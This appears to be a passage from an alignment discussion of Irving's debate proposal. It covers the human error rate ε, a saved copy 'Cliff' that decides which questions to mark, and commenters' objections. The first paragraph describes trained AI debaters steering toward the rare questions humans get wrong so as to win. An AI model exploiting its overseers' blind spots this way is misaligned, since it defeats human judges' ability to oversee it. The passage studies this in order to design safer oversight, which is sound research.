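The fraction ε also depends on which questions the developer counts. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they are normally asked, but trained debaters might ask only strange questions from that 1 percent. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer no protection. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

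Bob's rule would also be too large to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff whether to mark each question. The developer resets Cliff before each question so that earlier ones can't influence his answer, and tests him on a random sample to check that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which of an enormous number of questions matter, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

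A commenter objected that Bob might be able to mark every question relevant to a narrow topic, because those questions make up a tiny fraction of the total. Alice would then struggle to prove anything about that topic, even if she were right. It is also hard to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One respondent suggested comparing people's ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams who have more time, or raising ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lowering it slightly. The respondent acknowledged that the second method bases the limit on what is practical rather than what is safe.
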